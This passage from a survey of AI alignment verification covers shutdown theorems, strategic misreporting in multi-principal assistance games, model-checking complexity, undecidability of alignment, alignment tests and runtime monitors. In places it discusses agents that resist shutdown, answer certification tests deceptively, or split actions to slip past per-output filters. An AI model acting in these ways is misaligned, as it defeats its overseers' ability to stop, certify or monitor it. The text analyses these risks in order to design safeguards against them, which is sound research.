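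Later theorems make the conditions more explicit. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that the person never requests a needless shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The latter is hard to meet, since a supervisor may press the switch because of something the robot hasn't noticed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an impossibility result for agents that only maximise expected reward, in a setting where shutdown earns zero reward forever and even catastrophic states earn a slightly positive reward. Such an agent would continue a catastrophe rather than shut down.

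Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, and which works even if the programmers have made large errors elsewhere. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or damage it. This is close to how an online institution works, because the module enforces a rule without relying on the robot's beliefs. The drawback is that it also obeys the toddler. That seems acceptable for a machine that could do serious damage, provided that an unnecessary stop does little harm, but it may not be acceptable for a car on a motorway.

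### Several people and a reason to exaggerate

When a robot assists one person, both want the same thing, so the person has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards. Each person still cares about their own reward, so each may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

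Suppose a robot sets an office's temperature to the average of two requests. Ana wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 24, so honest requests give 21. But Ben can get 24 by asking for 30. Ana then asks for less, and Ben for more, until they reach the lowest and highest requests the robot accepts. If those limits are 10 and 30, the temperature is 20. If the upper limit were 34, the temperature would be 22, even though Ana's and Ben's preferences would be the same. In both cases, the robot learns only which of them prefers a warmer office.

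For three people choosing one number, taking the median would remove this incentive. For more general choices, no rule does so at an acceptable cost. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard to demonstrations, meaning tasks that people perform to show the robot what they like. Suppose that the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does later, and that the method involves no chance. If everybody then has a best demonstration regardless of what others do, the method must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. (Arrow's theorem, by contrast, makes trouble even if everybody is honest.)

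They tested this on a 5-by-6 grid, where two simulated people each demonstrated a route and the robot learned one reward function from both. The second person's best demonstration was honest when the first person had similar tastes. But when the first person valued only a feature that the second didn't care about, the program found a misleading route that worked better for the second person than an honest one. As in Ben's case, the route aimed for twice what the second person wanted minus what the first had shown. Finding such a route takes little computation, so people can't rely on manipulation being too difficult.

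*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with the same main title, compares this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its users' messages, and in less than a day a group of pranksters had used extreme inputs to teach it to make racist remarks, with no penalty for doing so.

The follow-up's remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose three people vote on three options, ties are broken at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. If two of them vote for the two different options that the third likes less, an honest vote by the third creates a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for their second favourite makes it win. So lying can benefit a voter whose second favourite is worth more than 1/3, such as one with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

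Now suppose that each voter also receives the option they vote for. By lying, this person would lose 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and gain only 0.4 − 0.33 = 0.07, so they vote honestly. The share of possible utilities for which lying can benefit a voter falls from one third to one ninth. In general, if rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*, and people give their own demonstration more than *M* times the weight of the robot's later actions, honesty is always best. Fickinger and colleagues call a system "collegial" if people get enough of their reward through their own work.

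This remedy is weakest when a robot does nearly all the work, which is also when people would most want a guarantee. People's own contributions then matter very little, so they again have an incentive to exaggerate. An operator could instead charge for extreme requests, but the charge would be less of a burden for rich users.

A robot that learns only which option each person prefers can fail to maximise their total reward, even if their demonstrations are honest. Suppose two people value option A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, and a third values A at 0 and B at 1. Two of the three choose A, but B has the higher total value, 1.98 against 1.02. A proof that a robot maximises its users' total reward therefore depends on their demonstrations being honest and showing how strongly they feel.

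### Values that change, partly because of the system

In the original assistance game, what the person wants (θ) is fixed, although the robot's beliefs about it can change. Tzeng and Dignum object to static objectives because values evolve with culture and experience. A system aligned with a society's priorities may become misaligned if that society comes to care more about sustainability. They add that behaviour also shapes values, so a system that changes what people do may change what they care about.

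The robot may also change how well people supervise it. Suppose a person starts out checking every proposal carefully, with an error rate of 0.1. After a year of good proposals, she approves nearly everything and misses half of the bad ones. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 instead of 5. If she stops checking altogether, it is worth 2, the same as acting without her. The robot's reliability has then removed its reason to defer, and no theorem that assumes a fixed *e* covers this.

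A system can also meet a specification by changing people instead of serving them. If the traffic system must keep at least 80% of residents satisfied, it could do so by reducing the noise, or by leaving the noise as it is until residents lower their expectations and those who mind most move away. Judging the result by the residents' original values would rule out the second method, but it would also ignore people who had changed their minds for good reasons. Judging by their current values would reward the system for wearing them down. The designer therefore has to specify which influences on people's values are acceptable, which is itself a value judgment.

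Some researchers want "bidirectional" alignment, in which people learn to engage critically with AI systems while the systems adapt to them (Shen and Pataranutaporn, 2025, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*). The literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) accepts that AI systems may influence people's values for the better but warns of the political and ethical risks. The studies it covers mostly consider developers and users, which would leave out a resident beside the gates who doesn't drive.

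*Co-Alignment* (2025) tests mutual adaptation in a navigation task. Pairs in which both partners adapted succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. The method uses a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions to limit how far the partners' behaviour may move. The paper also reports 23% better robustness in unfamiliar conditions. However, it leaves tests with human subjects to future work, and its episodes lasted only 80 steps. The experiment shows that two programs coordinate better when both adapt, but it can't show whether people would approve of how adapting had changed them.

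*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes a much longer view and models populations of humans and AI systems that evolve together. It defines alignment by behaviour and its consequences for reproduction rather than by what an AI system is trying to do. It generally assumes that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever type grows best in current conditions, but notes that delays could change the outcome. A designer could use a model like this to identify pressures for or against alignment, but not to guarantee anything about a particular marketplace.

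### What happens to the old proof

When people's values change, somebody has to revise the specification. The old proof remains correct, but it may now establish the wrong thing.

If the new specification is weaker, the old proof is enough. For example, if the city raises the limit for its traffic zone from 500 vehicles to 600, a proof that the system never exceeds 500 also proves that it never exceeds 600.

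If the city lowers the limit to 400, the designer needs a new rule for the gates and a new proof. If 480 vehicles are in the zone when the new limit takes effect, the system immediately violates its specification, and refusing entry doesn't remove any of them. The designer can prove that no vehicle enters until the count is below 400, and that once the count has fallen to 400, it never exceeds 400 again. But whether the count falls that far depends on drivers choosing to leave, so the designer can't prove that it will.

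People can also change while the specification stays the same. The gate's guarantee still holds in that case, because its proof assumes nothing about drivers' preferences, but a guarantee based on equilibria may fail. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fine of 4 makes cooperating better by only 1, so players who come to value beating each other at more than 1 will defect despite the fine. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions about the players' preferences are no longer true, and only monitoring the system in use would reveal this.

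Noriega and Plaza divide the people involved in such a system into owners, builders and users. The owner commissions the system and decides whether to update it or shut it down. But throughout the system's lifetime, Noriega and Plaza want all three groups to agree on the values and how to measure them. Each group would assess the system by its own values as well as by the agreed ones. That could reveal early that revision is needed, for example if the traffic still met every agreed target but residents were increasingly unhappy with it.

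Consensus is hard to reach in a city. Noriega and Plaza mention that the system may be withdrawn if people fail to agree on values. In practice, the old specification is more likely to stay in force, which favours whoever benefits from it. For example, if the current limit is 500 and residents want 400 while drivers want 600, it stays at 500 until they agree. The designers could give every specification an expiry date, but they would then have to decide beforehand what the gates do if the date passes without an agreement.

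## Verifying the claim and the limits of computation

Once people have settled on a specification, somebody has to show that the system meets it. With ethical rewards, the proof comes from a theorem about how the designer sets the rewards. In model checking, a more general method, the designer gives a program a finished model and a formula, and the program checks whether the model satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, the program can often produce a run that violates the formula, which shows the designer what to fix.

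### From a value to a formula

The earliest model checkers dealt with closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own internal states. Most real systems constantly interact with others, so Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, calls closed-system techniques "quite useless in practice".

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express what agents can bring about in an open system. G *p* means that *p* holds from now on, and F *p* means that *p* holds at some point. Putting ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front of either means that the agents in group A have a strategy that makes it true, whatever the other agents do. The model lists the states, the actions each agent can take in each state, and the next state for every combination of actions. It also records which states each agent can't tell apart.

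Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and let the gap be the difference between the two players' total gains. A round changes the gap by 9 if exactly one player defects, and otherwise leaves it alone. Suppose that fairness means that the gap never exceeds 9. The formula

⟨⟨α⟩⟩ G (gap ≤ 9)

then reads: "α has a strategy that keeps the gap at 9 or less for ever, whatever β does."

The formula is true because α can cooperate unless β is ahead, and defect when β is. From a level position, the players then either stay level or β goes 9 ahead. Once β is ahead, α's defection either leaves the gap at 9 or closes it. The gap can grow larger if α never changes its action. β can get 18 ahead by defecting twice if α always cooperates, and α gets 18 ahead if it always defects and β cooperates twice.

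A program can find this out without guessing a strategy. The totals grow for ever, but the model needs only five states: level, α or β ahead by 9, and α or β ahead by more. The standard algorithm, as summarised in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023), starts from a candidate set of states and works backwards through what the group can achieve at each step. Here it starts with the three states that satisfy the property. It deletes any state where α has no action that keeps the system inside the set whatever β does, and repeats this until nothing changes, which in this case means deleting nothing. For the stricter formula ⟨⟨α⟩⟩ G (gap = 0), it starts with only the level state. Whichever action α picks, β can pick the other, so the program deletes that state and the formula is false.

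These formulas describe abilities, so ⟨⟨α⟩⟩ G (gap ≤ 9) doesn't show that α will keep the game fair. The designer can build in the strategy if she writes α's program, but not if α is a person. For some values, though, the ability itself is what matters. ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩ F (Ana has left) means that Ana can leave the system whatever the others do. That is a reasonable formula for one part of autonomy, and the system would serve autonomy less well if it made her leave.

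ATL can't express the claim that every equilibrium has some property, because its formulas don't refer to particular strategies. Formulas in Strategy Logic do, so a designer can write one that means "for every strategy *x* and every strategy *y*, if neither player could do better by switching, then the gap stays at 9 or less when α follows *x* and β follows *y*."

### How the model grows

The simulated firefighter in the work on protocols has 400 states, which a program can search in an instant. Ten agents with 400 states each have up to 400¹⁰ joint states, or about 10²⁶. Checking a billion of them per second would take more than three billion years. If each agent has five actions, each joint state also allows almost ten million combinations of actions.

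Real teams usually have fewer joint states than that because their members share an environment. Suppose ten firefighters in one building share everything except their health, which has four levels. They then have 100 × 4¹⁰ joint states, or about 100 million, which a computer can handle.

If the property depends only on how many firefighters are in each state of health, the program can store those counts instead of each firefighter's state. There are 286 ways to divide ten people among four levels, so 28,600 states are enough. This works only if the firefighters are interchangeable. If only one of them can operate the pump, the model has to track her separately, and it grows to 88,000 states. If the designer overlooks her role, the check will run faster, but the model won't match the actual team.

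Theorists usually state the complexity of model checking in terms of the size of the model, which can make the problem sound easier than it is. When every agent sees the whole state, checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the number of joint states, but that number may grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### What agents can see and remember

Malvone collects the known results for several logics. ATL∗ extends ATL by letting designers combine temporal conditions more freely. The table gives the worst-case computational complexity.

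| | Full view, full memory | Partial view, no memory | Partial view, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ATL** | polynomial time | polynomial time with the help of an NP solver | undecidable |
| **ATL∗** | doubly exponential time | polynomial memory | undecidable |
| **Strategy Logic** | beyond any fixed tower of exponentials | polynomial memory | undecidable |

Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and has 309 digits for *n* = 10. "Undecidable" means no program gives the right answer for every model and formula, however long it runs. Claims about equilibria fall in the bottom row, although Malvone mentions restricted versions of Strategy Logic that need no more computation than ATL or ATL∗.

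A partial view changes what agents can achieve as well as what a program can check. Suppose α learns neither β's moves nor its own payoffs. ATL strategies are deterministic, so α can only follow a fixed sequence of moves, and at least two of its first three moves must be the same. If α cooperates twice, a β that always defects gets 18 ahead, and if α defects twice, α gets 18 ahead of a β that always cooperates. So ⟨⟨α⟩⟩ G (gap ≤ 9) is now false. The algorithm that works backwards would not detect this, because it chooses an action for each state separately, while α has to act the same way in all states it can't tell apart.

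The problem becomes undecidable when agents with a partial view also have memory. Researchers had repeated this claim since the original work on ATL, which relied on an unpublished argument. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. It uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt.

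The model in the proof has three agents. Agents 1 and 2 must keep the system out of an error state forever, while agent 3 chooses which branch the game takes. Agents 1 and 2 each see only one fact about the current state, and they see different facts. Many histories therefore look alike to each of them, and an agent must make the same move after all histories it cannot tell apart.

Dima and Ţiplea arrange the histories like cells along the machine's tape. Agent 1 confuses a history with its neighbour on one side, and agent 2 confuses it with its neighbour on the other. A move that suits one cell therefore forces a move in the next, and the two agents can avoid the error state only by reproducing the machine's computation. They can do this forever if and only if the machine never halts. A program that could always tell whether they have a safe strategy would therefore also solve the halting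 problem. The strategies are easy to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from what the agents can't see.

Three agents and one simple safety property are enough to make the problem undecidable, and a market with private information meets these conditions. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) describes two ways to make the problem decidable. One is to consider only memoryless strategies, as the model checker MCMAS does. The other is to restrict who knows what, for example by requiring agents to broadcast information or by arranging their knowledge in a hierarchy.

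In *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2018) prove that Strategy Logic is decidable for "hierarchical instances". Roughly, each strategy that the formula introduces must rest on at least as much information as the strategies introduced before it. The later version, *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020), applies this to equilibria. If the players' observations form a hierarchy and their strategies are deterministic, a program can decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists. This could suit an organisation in which a manager sees everything a clerk sees and an auditor sees everything the manager sees, but not a sealed-bid auction, where bidders know their own bids and not each other's. A decidable problem can also take very long to solve. Even with full information, which is the simplest hierarchy, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the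 time needed to check Strategy Logic formulas in the worst case.

Malvone favours natural strategies, which are short ordered lists of rules, such as "If β is ahead, defect; otherwise cooperate". Checking what agents can achieve with such strategies never needs more than polynomial memory, even when agents have a partial view and their rules refer to the past. Natural strategies may also describe human participants better, since people can't follow a strategy that depends on every detail of a long history. Researchers have so far measured a strategy's complexity by counting the symbols in its conditions, but how it should be measured is still an open question.

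Whether a simplification is safe depends on whose abilities the designer is checking. If she restricts her own agents to strategies without memory and finds one that works, the result also holds for agents with memory, since they can follow the same strategy. But if she wants to prove that no group of bidders can rig an auction, checking only bidders without memory may miss a scheme in which they take turns winning by remembering who won last. She should instead assume that the bidders see everything. Under that assumption, a program can check an ATL formula in polynomial time, and if the bidders can't rig the auction, they can't do it with less information either. However, she may reject a sound auction because of a scheme that would require bidders to see one another's sealed bids.

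### Rice's theorem and systems built to be provable

The undecidability of ATL concerns groups with partial information, but a similar problem arises with a single program. In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

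Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this to alignment in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. A program is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Suppose a verifier could always correctly determine whether a program is aligned. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code. If the result is "aligned", the program gives an output that the judge rejects. If the result is "misaligned", it gives only outputs that the judge approves. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so a verifier that is always correct can't exist.

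The argument is correct, but it rules out only a verifier that works for every possible program. Some programs are easy to verify, such as one consisting of the single instruction "cooperate", which always cooperates. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to start from operations already proved to be aligned and combine them in ways that preserve alignment. This method can produce infinitely many provably aligned programs, but it leaves out many aligned programs whose alignment nobody can prove.

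Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt after a limited number of steps, because a judge can't assess an output that never arrives. Once a program is certain to halt, the designer can add a filter that passes each output to the judge and returns a harmless default if the judge disapproves. Every output then has the judge's approval, whatever the program inside does. They caution that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't achieve it.

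For verification to be decidable, the designer must limit the size of a program's inputs as well as ensure that it halts. For example, a program could receive a number *n*, run another program for *n* steps, and output "bad" if that program has stopped by then and "good" if it hasn't. The first program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs "bad" requires deciding whether the other program ever stops, which is Turing's halting problem. Melo and colleagues limit input size in their main example, a neural network with inputs of fixed length.

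The guarantee can fail when an agent calls the model in a loop. A language model that produces at most 1,000 words always halts, but an agent that keeps calling it may not. Even if the agent halts, the judge may have assessed each output only on its own. Suppose the judge approves any payment of up to €100. One agent could then move €100,000 by making 1,000 approved payments of €100, and so could 1,000 agents making one payment each. The filter in a multiagent system has to evaluate the combined effect of these actions, so it needs access to the shared state.

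Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the system after a set number of steps, or a penalty that grows until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much safer because it works whatever the agent's goals are, while the penalty works only if the agent weighs it as the designer intended. They also propose limits such as 2⁸⁰ steps as tractable. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 38 million years, so a designer who wants to test a system exhaustively would have to set a far lower limit.

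Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects this way out. He accepts that a program can check one fixed, finite system by searching it, though this may take an impractical amount of computation. But he argues that a general AI which rewrites its own code could turn into any finite system, so its guarantee would have to cover all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita then extends Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that nobody can certify lasting safety unless the system has stopped changing what it computes.

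His own example shows that this conclusion goes too far. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification produces a program that answers for no input other than 0. Every modified program is therefore unsafe, which anybody can predict without computing anything. No algorithm can decide in the example whether the program was safe before the modification, but his conclusion assumes people already know this.

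A guarantee about a system can also hold while the system keeps changing. The traffic system with a limit of 500 vehicles could rewrite its route planner every night, and the proof of the limit would still hold as long as the system couldn't alter the code that controls the gates. More generally, a system could be designed to accept a change to its own code only if the change comes with a valid proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. That may be so, but a city doesn't need a traffic system that can turn into any possible program.

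He also argues that no verifier can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and fast. The designer should give up completeness. The operator of an open marketplace can't have a screening program that correctly sorts every agent outsiders might bring, but it can require a proof of safety and turn away agents that lack one, including some harmless ones. Requiring proofs also answers his objection that an AI supervising another AI would need its own supervisor, and so on. A proof checker can reject anything it can't confirm, so it doesn't have to analyze arbitrary programs, and it can be small enough for people to verify it once.

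### How much communication agreement takes

The difficulty of getting people and machines to agree in the first place is a separate question from undecidability. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long agreement takes when the agents are capable and willing to cooperate. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), measures this difficulty by the number of bits the agents have to exchange.

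There are *N* agents, some of them people, and *M* objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every state in a finite set a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the true one, and each has some private information. They send messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective and every pair of agents, the scores the two expect differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

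Nayebi proves that there are cases in which any method needs a number of bits of at least the order of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. He proves a higher bound for methods that shift beliefs only gradually and first bring the agents to a common starting belief. That bound also grows with the product of the number of states, *D*, and the distance between the agents' initial beliefs.

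If 1,000 residents have to agree on five objectives to within 0.01, the general bound is about 33 million bits, leaving out the constant factor. That is roughly 4 megabytes, which is trivial for computers, but people couldn't do it because each resident would have to give about 33,000 yes-or-no answers. When Nayebi describes "all human values" as intractable, he assumes that the number of objectives is enormous, possibly exponential in the size of the problem.

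Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds, using on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For the same residents and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 5 × 10²⁹. Nayebi describes his upper and lower bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms, but they can differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude. The number of messages a town actually needs could fall anywhere between them, or below both if its objectives are easier than the worst case.

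These results assume agents that update their beliefs perfectly and know what kind of information each of the others has. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's method can take time exponential in the number of states. In one illustration with two agents and one objective, his formula gives a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits. This is an upper bound for his method, and doesn't show that two agents need that many steps. But he also proves that any method that relies on sampling, as his does, can need exponentially many samples to find a rare state on which the agents disagree.

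The assumptions only partly fit multiagent design. The designer of an open marketplace can't know what information its participants have. This doesn't matter much for the lower bounds, because a task that is hard for ideal agents doesn't get easier for ordinary ones. It matters a great deal for the method that always succeeds, which also relies on honest messages, even though people may gain by exaggerating.

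More importantly, the agents in this model share each objective and disagree only about the facts. The model therefore doesn't cover a conflict like the one between Ana and Ben, who may agree on every fact but want the office at 18 and 24 degrees respectively. Many systems also don't require agreement. Bidders in an auction only have to follow the rules, and a designer who aggregates values needs people's reports, not a consensus. If 1,000 residents each report five 7-bit scores, the total is 35,000 bits, about a thousandth of Nayebi's figure.

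His practical advice applies even where the model doesn't fit. He recommends using fewer objectives, communicating in ways that exploit the structure of the task, and concentrating on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous. His example is his own small set of values for machines that accept correction. For the traffic system, this would mean proving that it respects the limit on vehicles and gives ambulances the right of way, and leaving the residents' views on street trees to ordinary politics.

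### Checking a neural network

All of this assumes that the designer knows what each agent does in each state. For an agent that has learned its behaviour, this information is in the weights of a neural network. Melo and colleagues point out that a feed-forward network, in which signals pass through a fixed number of layers, always halts. So if its input has *L* bits, a program can in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. A controller that reads two 8-bit sensors has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can test in a moment. A small 8-bit greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits, and no computer will ever test 2⁶²⁷² inputs.

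Using the network's structure is often better. Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network is a linear function, which a program can check over a whole range of inputs at once.

Suppose that α's network takes β's lead in units of 9, called *x*, and computes

score = 1 − 2 × max(0, *x*)

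α cooperates if the score is positive and defects otherwise. If *x* is 0 or less, the score is 1, so α cooperates. If *x* is 1 or more, the score is at most −1, so α defects. These two checks cover infinitely many inputs. They also prove that the network follows the strategy "cooperate unless β is ahead", at least for leads that are multiples of 9, and no others occur in the game. Together with the result from model checking, this proves that the network keeps the gap at 9 or less, provided that it receives the correct lead.

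The example has one unit and so two cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Many never occur, and Melo and colleagues cite a procedure by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun that enumerates the ones that do. A program can also calculate bounds instead of separating the cases. For instance, if *x* lies between 1 and 3, the score lies between −5 and −1, which proves that α defects. In deep networks, such bounds can become too loose to prove a property that is true.

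These methods suit properties of the form "for every input in this range, the output stays in that range". For example, a controller brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than 10 metres, or slightly brightening a picture doesn't change its label. The claim that a network recognises pedestrians can't be stated in this form, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. Language models have this problem with most of what people care about. They also have far more inputs, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms.

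Filtering a network's output can make a proof independent of the network's size. If the network should output a probability, the designer can replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The same proof that the output lies between 0 and 1 then holds whether the network has one unit or a trillion. For text, the filter needs a way to recognise harmful answers, which in practice is another trained model. Melo and colleagues give the example of Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful outputs of language models but come without a proof because they are learned.

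### Proofs that AI systems write

For a long time, the effort of writing proofs was a strong reason to reserve formal verification for small and critical programs. AI systems are now reducing that effort by writing proofs in languages such as Lean. A program checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so it catches errors that readers could miss in an argument written in ordinary prose. This combination of AI-written proofs and automatic checking helped Google DeepMind's agents verify parts of the Signal protocol.

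A marketplace could then reasonably require a proof from every outside developer, since the developer's AI would do most of the proving and the operator would only run the checker. The impossibility results still hold, because an AI system is itself a program and so can't decide alignment for all programs either. A faster prover also doesn't shrink a model with 10²⁶ states, though it may find an argument that avoids searching them, as the proof about the traffic gates does.

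It also doesn't supply the specification. Tzeng and Dignum still list what "correct" alignment would look like among the open questions of verification and validation. If the AI also writes the formula, a small slip can change what the proof establishes. For example, it might write ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩ G (gap ≤ 9) instead of ⟨⟨α⟩⟩ G (gap ≤ 9). The formula then means only that the players can keep the game fair if both try. This is true even when α can't see what β does, although the intended formula is false in that case. A checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong formula, so somebody who knows what the players want has to read the formula first.

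## Gathering evidence about agents that cannot be verified

Some systems are too large to check exactly, and the operator of an open marketplace usually can't inspect the agents that outsiders bring. Without a proof, a designer can still estimate how the system behaves, test the agents, monitor them in use, and argue from all of this that the system is safe enough. The evidence gets weaker and depends on more assumptions roughly in that order.

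### Sampling with a margin of error

A designer who can simulate a system can run it many times and average the scores. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that gives such an average a margin of error. Suppose that the designer draws *n* paths independently and that every path's score must lie in a range of width *R*. Then, with a probability of at least 95%, the sample average is within

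*R* × √(ln 40 / 2*n*)

of the true average, whatever the distribution of scores within the range.

In the tax experiment, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds. A degree of alignment can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so *R* is 2 and the margin is about 0.019. They report only which norm ranked higher, but if α always cooperates and β tosses a coin, there are few enough paths to calculate the average alignment exactly. On the simplest measure of equality, it is −0.0590 without a tax and −0.0564 under the incremental tax. The gap of 0.0026 is about a seventh of the margin, so under these assumptions the sample can't confirm the ranking.

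A short proof solves this problem by narrowing the range of possible scores. On this measure, a path's score is minus one tenth of the inequality at the end. Inequality lies between 0 and 1, so every path scores between −0.1 and 0. *R* is therefore 0.1, and the margin falls to about 0.001. For both averages to be within their margins at once with 95% probability, the margins have to be slightly wider. They then add up to 0.0021, which is still less than the gap. Without the narrower range, the designer would need about five million paths for each norm.

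The margin also depends on how many norms the designer has tried. If she samples 100 norms and picks the one with the best average, that norm may have come out on top by luck. A margin that holds for all 100 at once is 0.0014 instead of 0.001, which is a small increase. However, she has to count the norms she discarded as well as those she reports.

Averages can hide rare disasters, so an evaluator may want to count violations separately. If none of 20,000 runs contains a violation, the true rate could still be about 1.5 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation.

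These bounds cover only the distribution the designer sampled. If β always defects instead of tossing a coin, the true score without a tax is −0.1. The estimate of −0.059 would still be correct for coin-tossers, and a larger sample of them would make it more precise without correcting it for a β that always defects.

### Tests designed to certify an agent

An operator may want to screen agents before admitting them, much as a driving test screens drivers. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, study how short such a test can be. They call an agent ε-aligned if, from every state, its policy comes within ε of the best achievable result, measured by the human's reward function. Exact alignment means that ε is 0. To verify it, the test only has to establish that every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the human, which it can do without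 discovering what the agent wants.

Suppose Ana wants α to maximize the players' combined gain, and α's reward is *w*₁ times its own gain plus *w*₂ times β's. If β cooperates, α can cooperate, which gives each player 6, or defect, which gives α 9 and β nothing. It prefers to cooperate if 6*w*₂ is greater than 3*w*₁. If β defects, α can cooperate, which gives α nothing and β 9, or defect, which gives each player 3. The condition for cooperating is the same, so knowing whether α prefers 6 for each player to 9 for itself alone is enough to tell whether it prefers to cooperate in either case.

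A selfish α fails this test, and so does an α that wants β to get as little as possible. An observer couldn't tell these two apart by watching them play, but the tester doesn't need to distinguish them. An α with no preference also fails, since it might choose either option.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can exactly verify a rational agent's alignment if its reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same features. The tester can ask for the weights, the rewards of particular states, the long-run values of states and actions, or preferences between courses of action. Asking about the rewards of states takes at most one question per feature. In one small grid world, where the agent has to reach a goal by a short route without entering the water, two comparisons between courses of action are enough to certify any rational agent with such a reward.

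The test depends heavily on the shared features. Suppose α cares only about equality. It prefers 6 for each player to 9 for itself alone, so it passes Ana's test. But if β defects, α prefers 3 for each to 0 for itself and 9 for β, so it defects too. The size of the gap between two gains isn't a weighted sum of the gains, so the test doesn't cover this agent. Ana can add the gap as a third feature and ask a second question about the case where β defects, but she has to think of that feature first. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, even learned by a neural network, and that robots can sometimes detect when a feature is missing and ask for it.

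The theorem also assumes that the agent answers truthfully. An agent that wants to enter a marketplace has a reason to give the answer that gets it in, whatever it plans to do afterwards. An operator could instead look at what agents do in chosen situations, but Brown and colleagues show that this can't certify exact alignment, because an agent that sometimes acts at random may choose correctly in the test and differently the next time. They tried three ways of choosing the situations, and the most accurate was nearly perfect in random grid worlds, though a test of this kind can still pass a misaligned agent.

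Most people can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's comparisons of routes in a driving simulator. With a simulated person's preferences, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, a test reached 72% accuracy.

A second theorem drops the assumption about weighted sums. If the tester can build any environment, two are enough to check whether a rational agent is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and human reward, even if the actions, transitions and discount factor differ. However, each of the two queries has to reveal the agent's whole policy, which nobody can write out for a language model.

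Even this theorem certifies one agent at a time, so the operator needs a separate argument that agents who pass will coordinate.

*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation on mobile robots, discusses the driver's test but checks alignment more directly, by comparing the robot's path with one that a person demonstrated. This method doesn't require a theory of the robot's goals, but it provides evidence only about the kinds of route that people demonstrated.

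### Watching the system in use

The operator tests an agent before admitting it, but the agent or its surroundings may change later. Osman and d'Inverno propose checking alignment while the system runs, which could catch such changes. They present this as a research aim, so how well such a monitor would work is still unknown.

A monitor can prevent a violation only if it detects the violation before it happens. In the mutual-aid community, a program that checks the log before accepting a request can refuse one that exceeds the member's limit. Like the gates of the traffic zone, it ensures that the limit holds on every run. A program that reads the log every night detects the violation only after somebody has given the extra help.

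Some properties, such as fairness, can only be checked across many events. Suppose members usually turn down 20% of requests but turn down 30% of those from one immigrant family, which asks for help 20 times a year. A standard statistical test at the 5% level needs about 110 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so detection would probably take more than five years. For a group that made 2,000 requests a year, it would take about three weeks. A fairness monitor is therefore slowest to detect unfair treatment of small groups, which may need it most.

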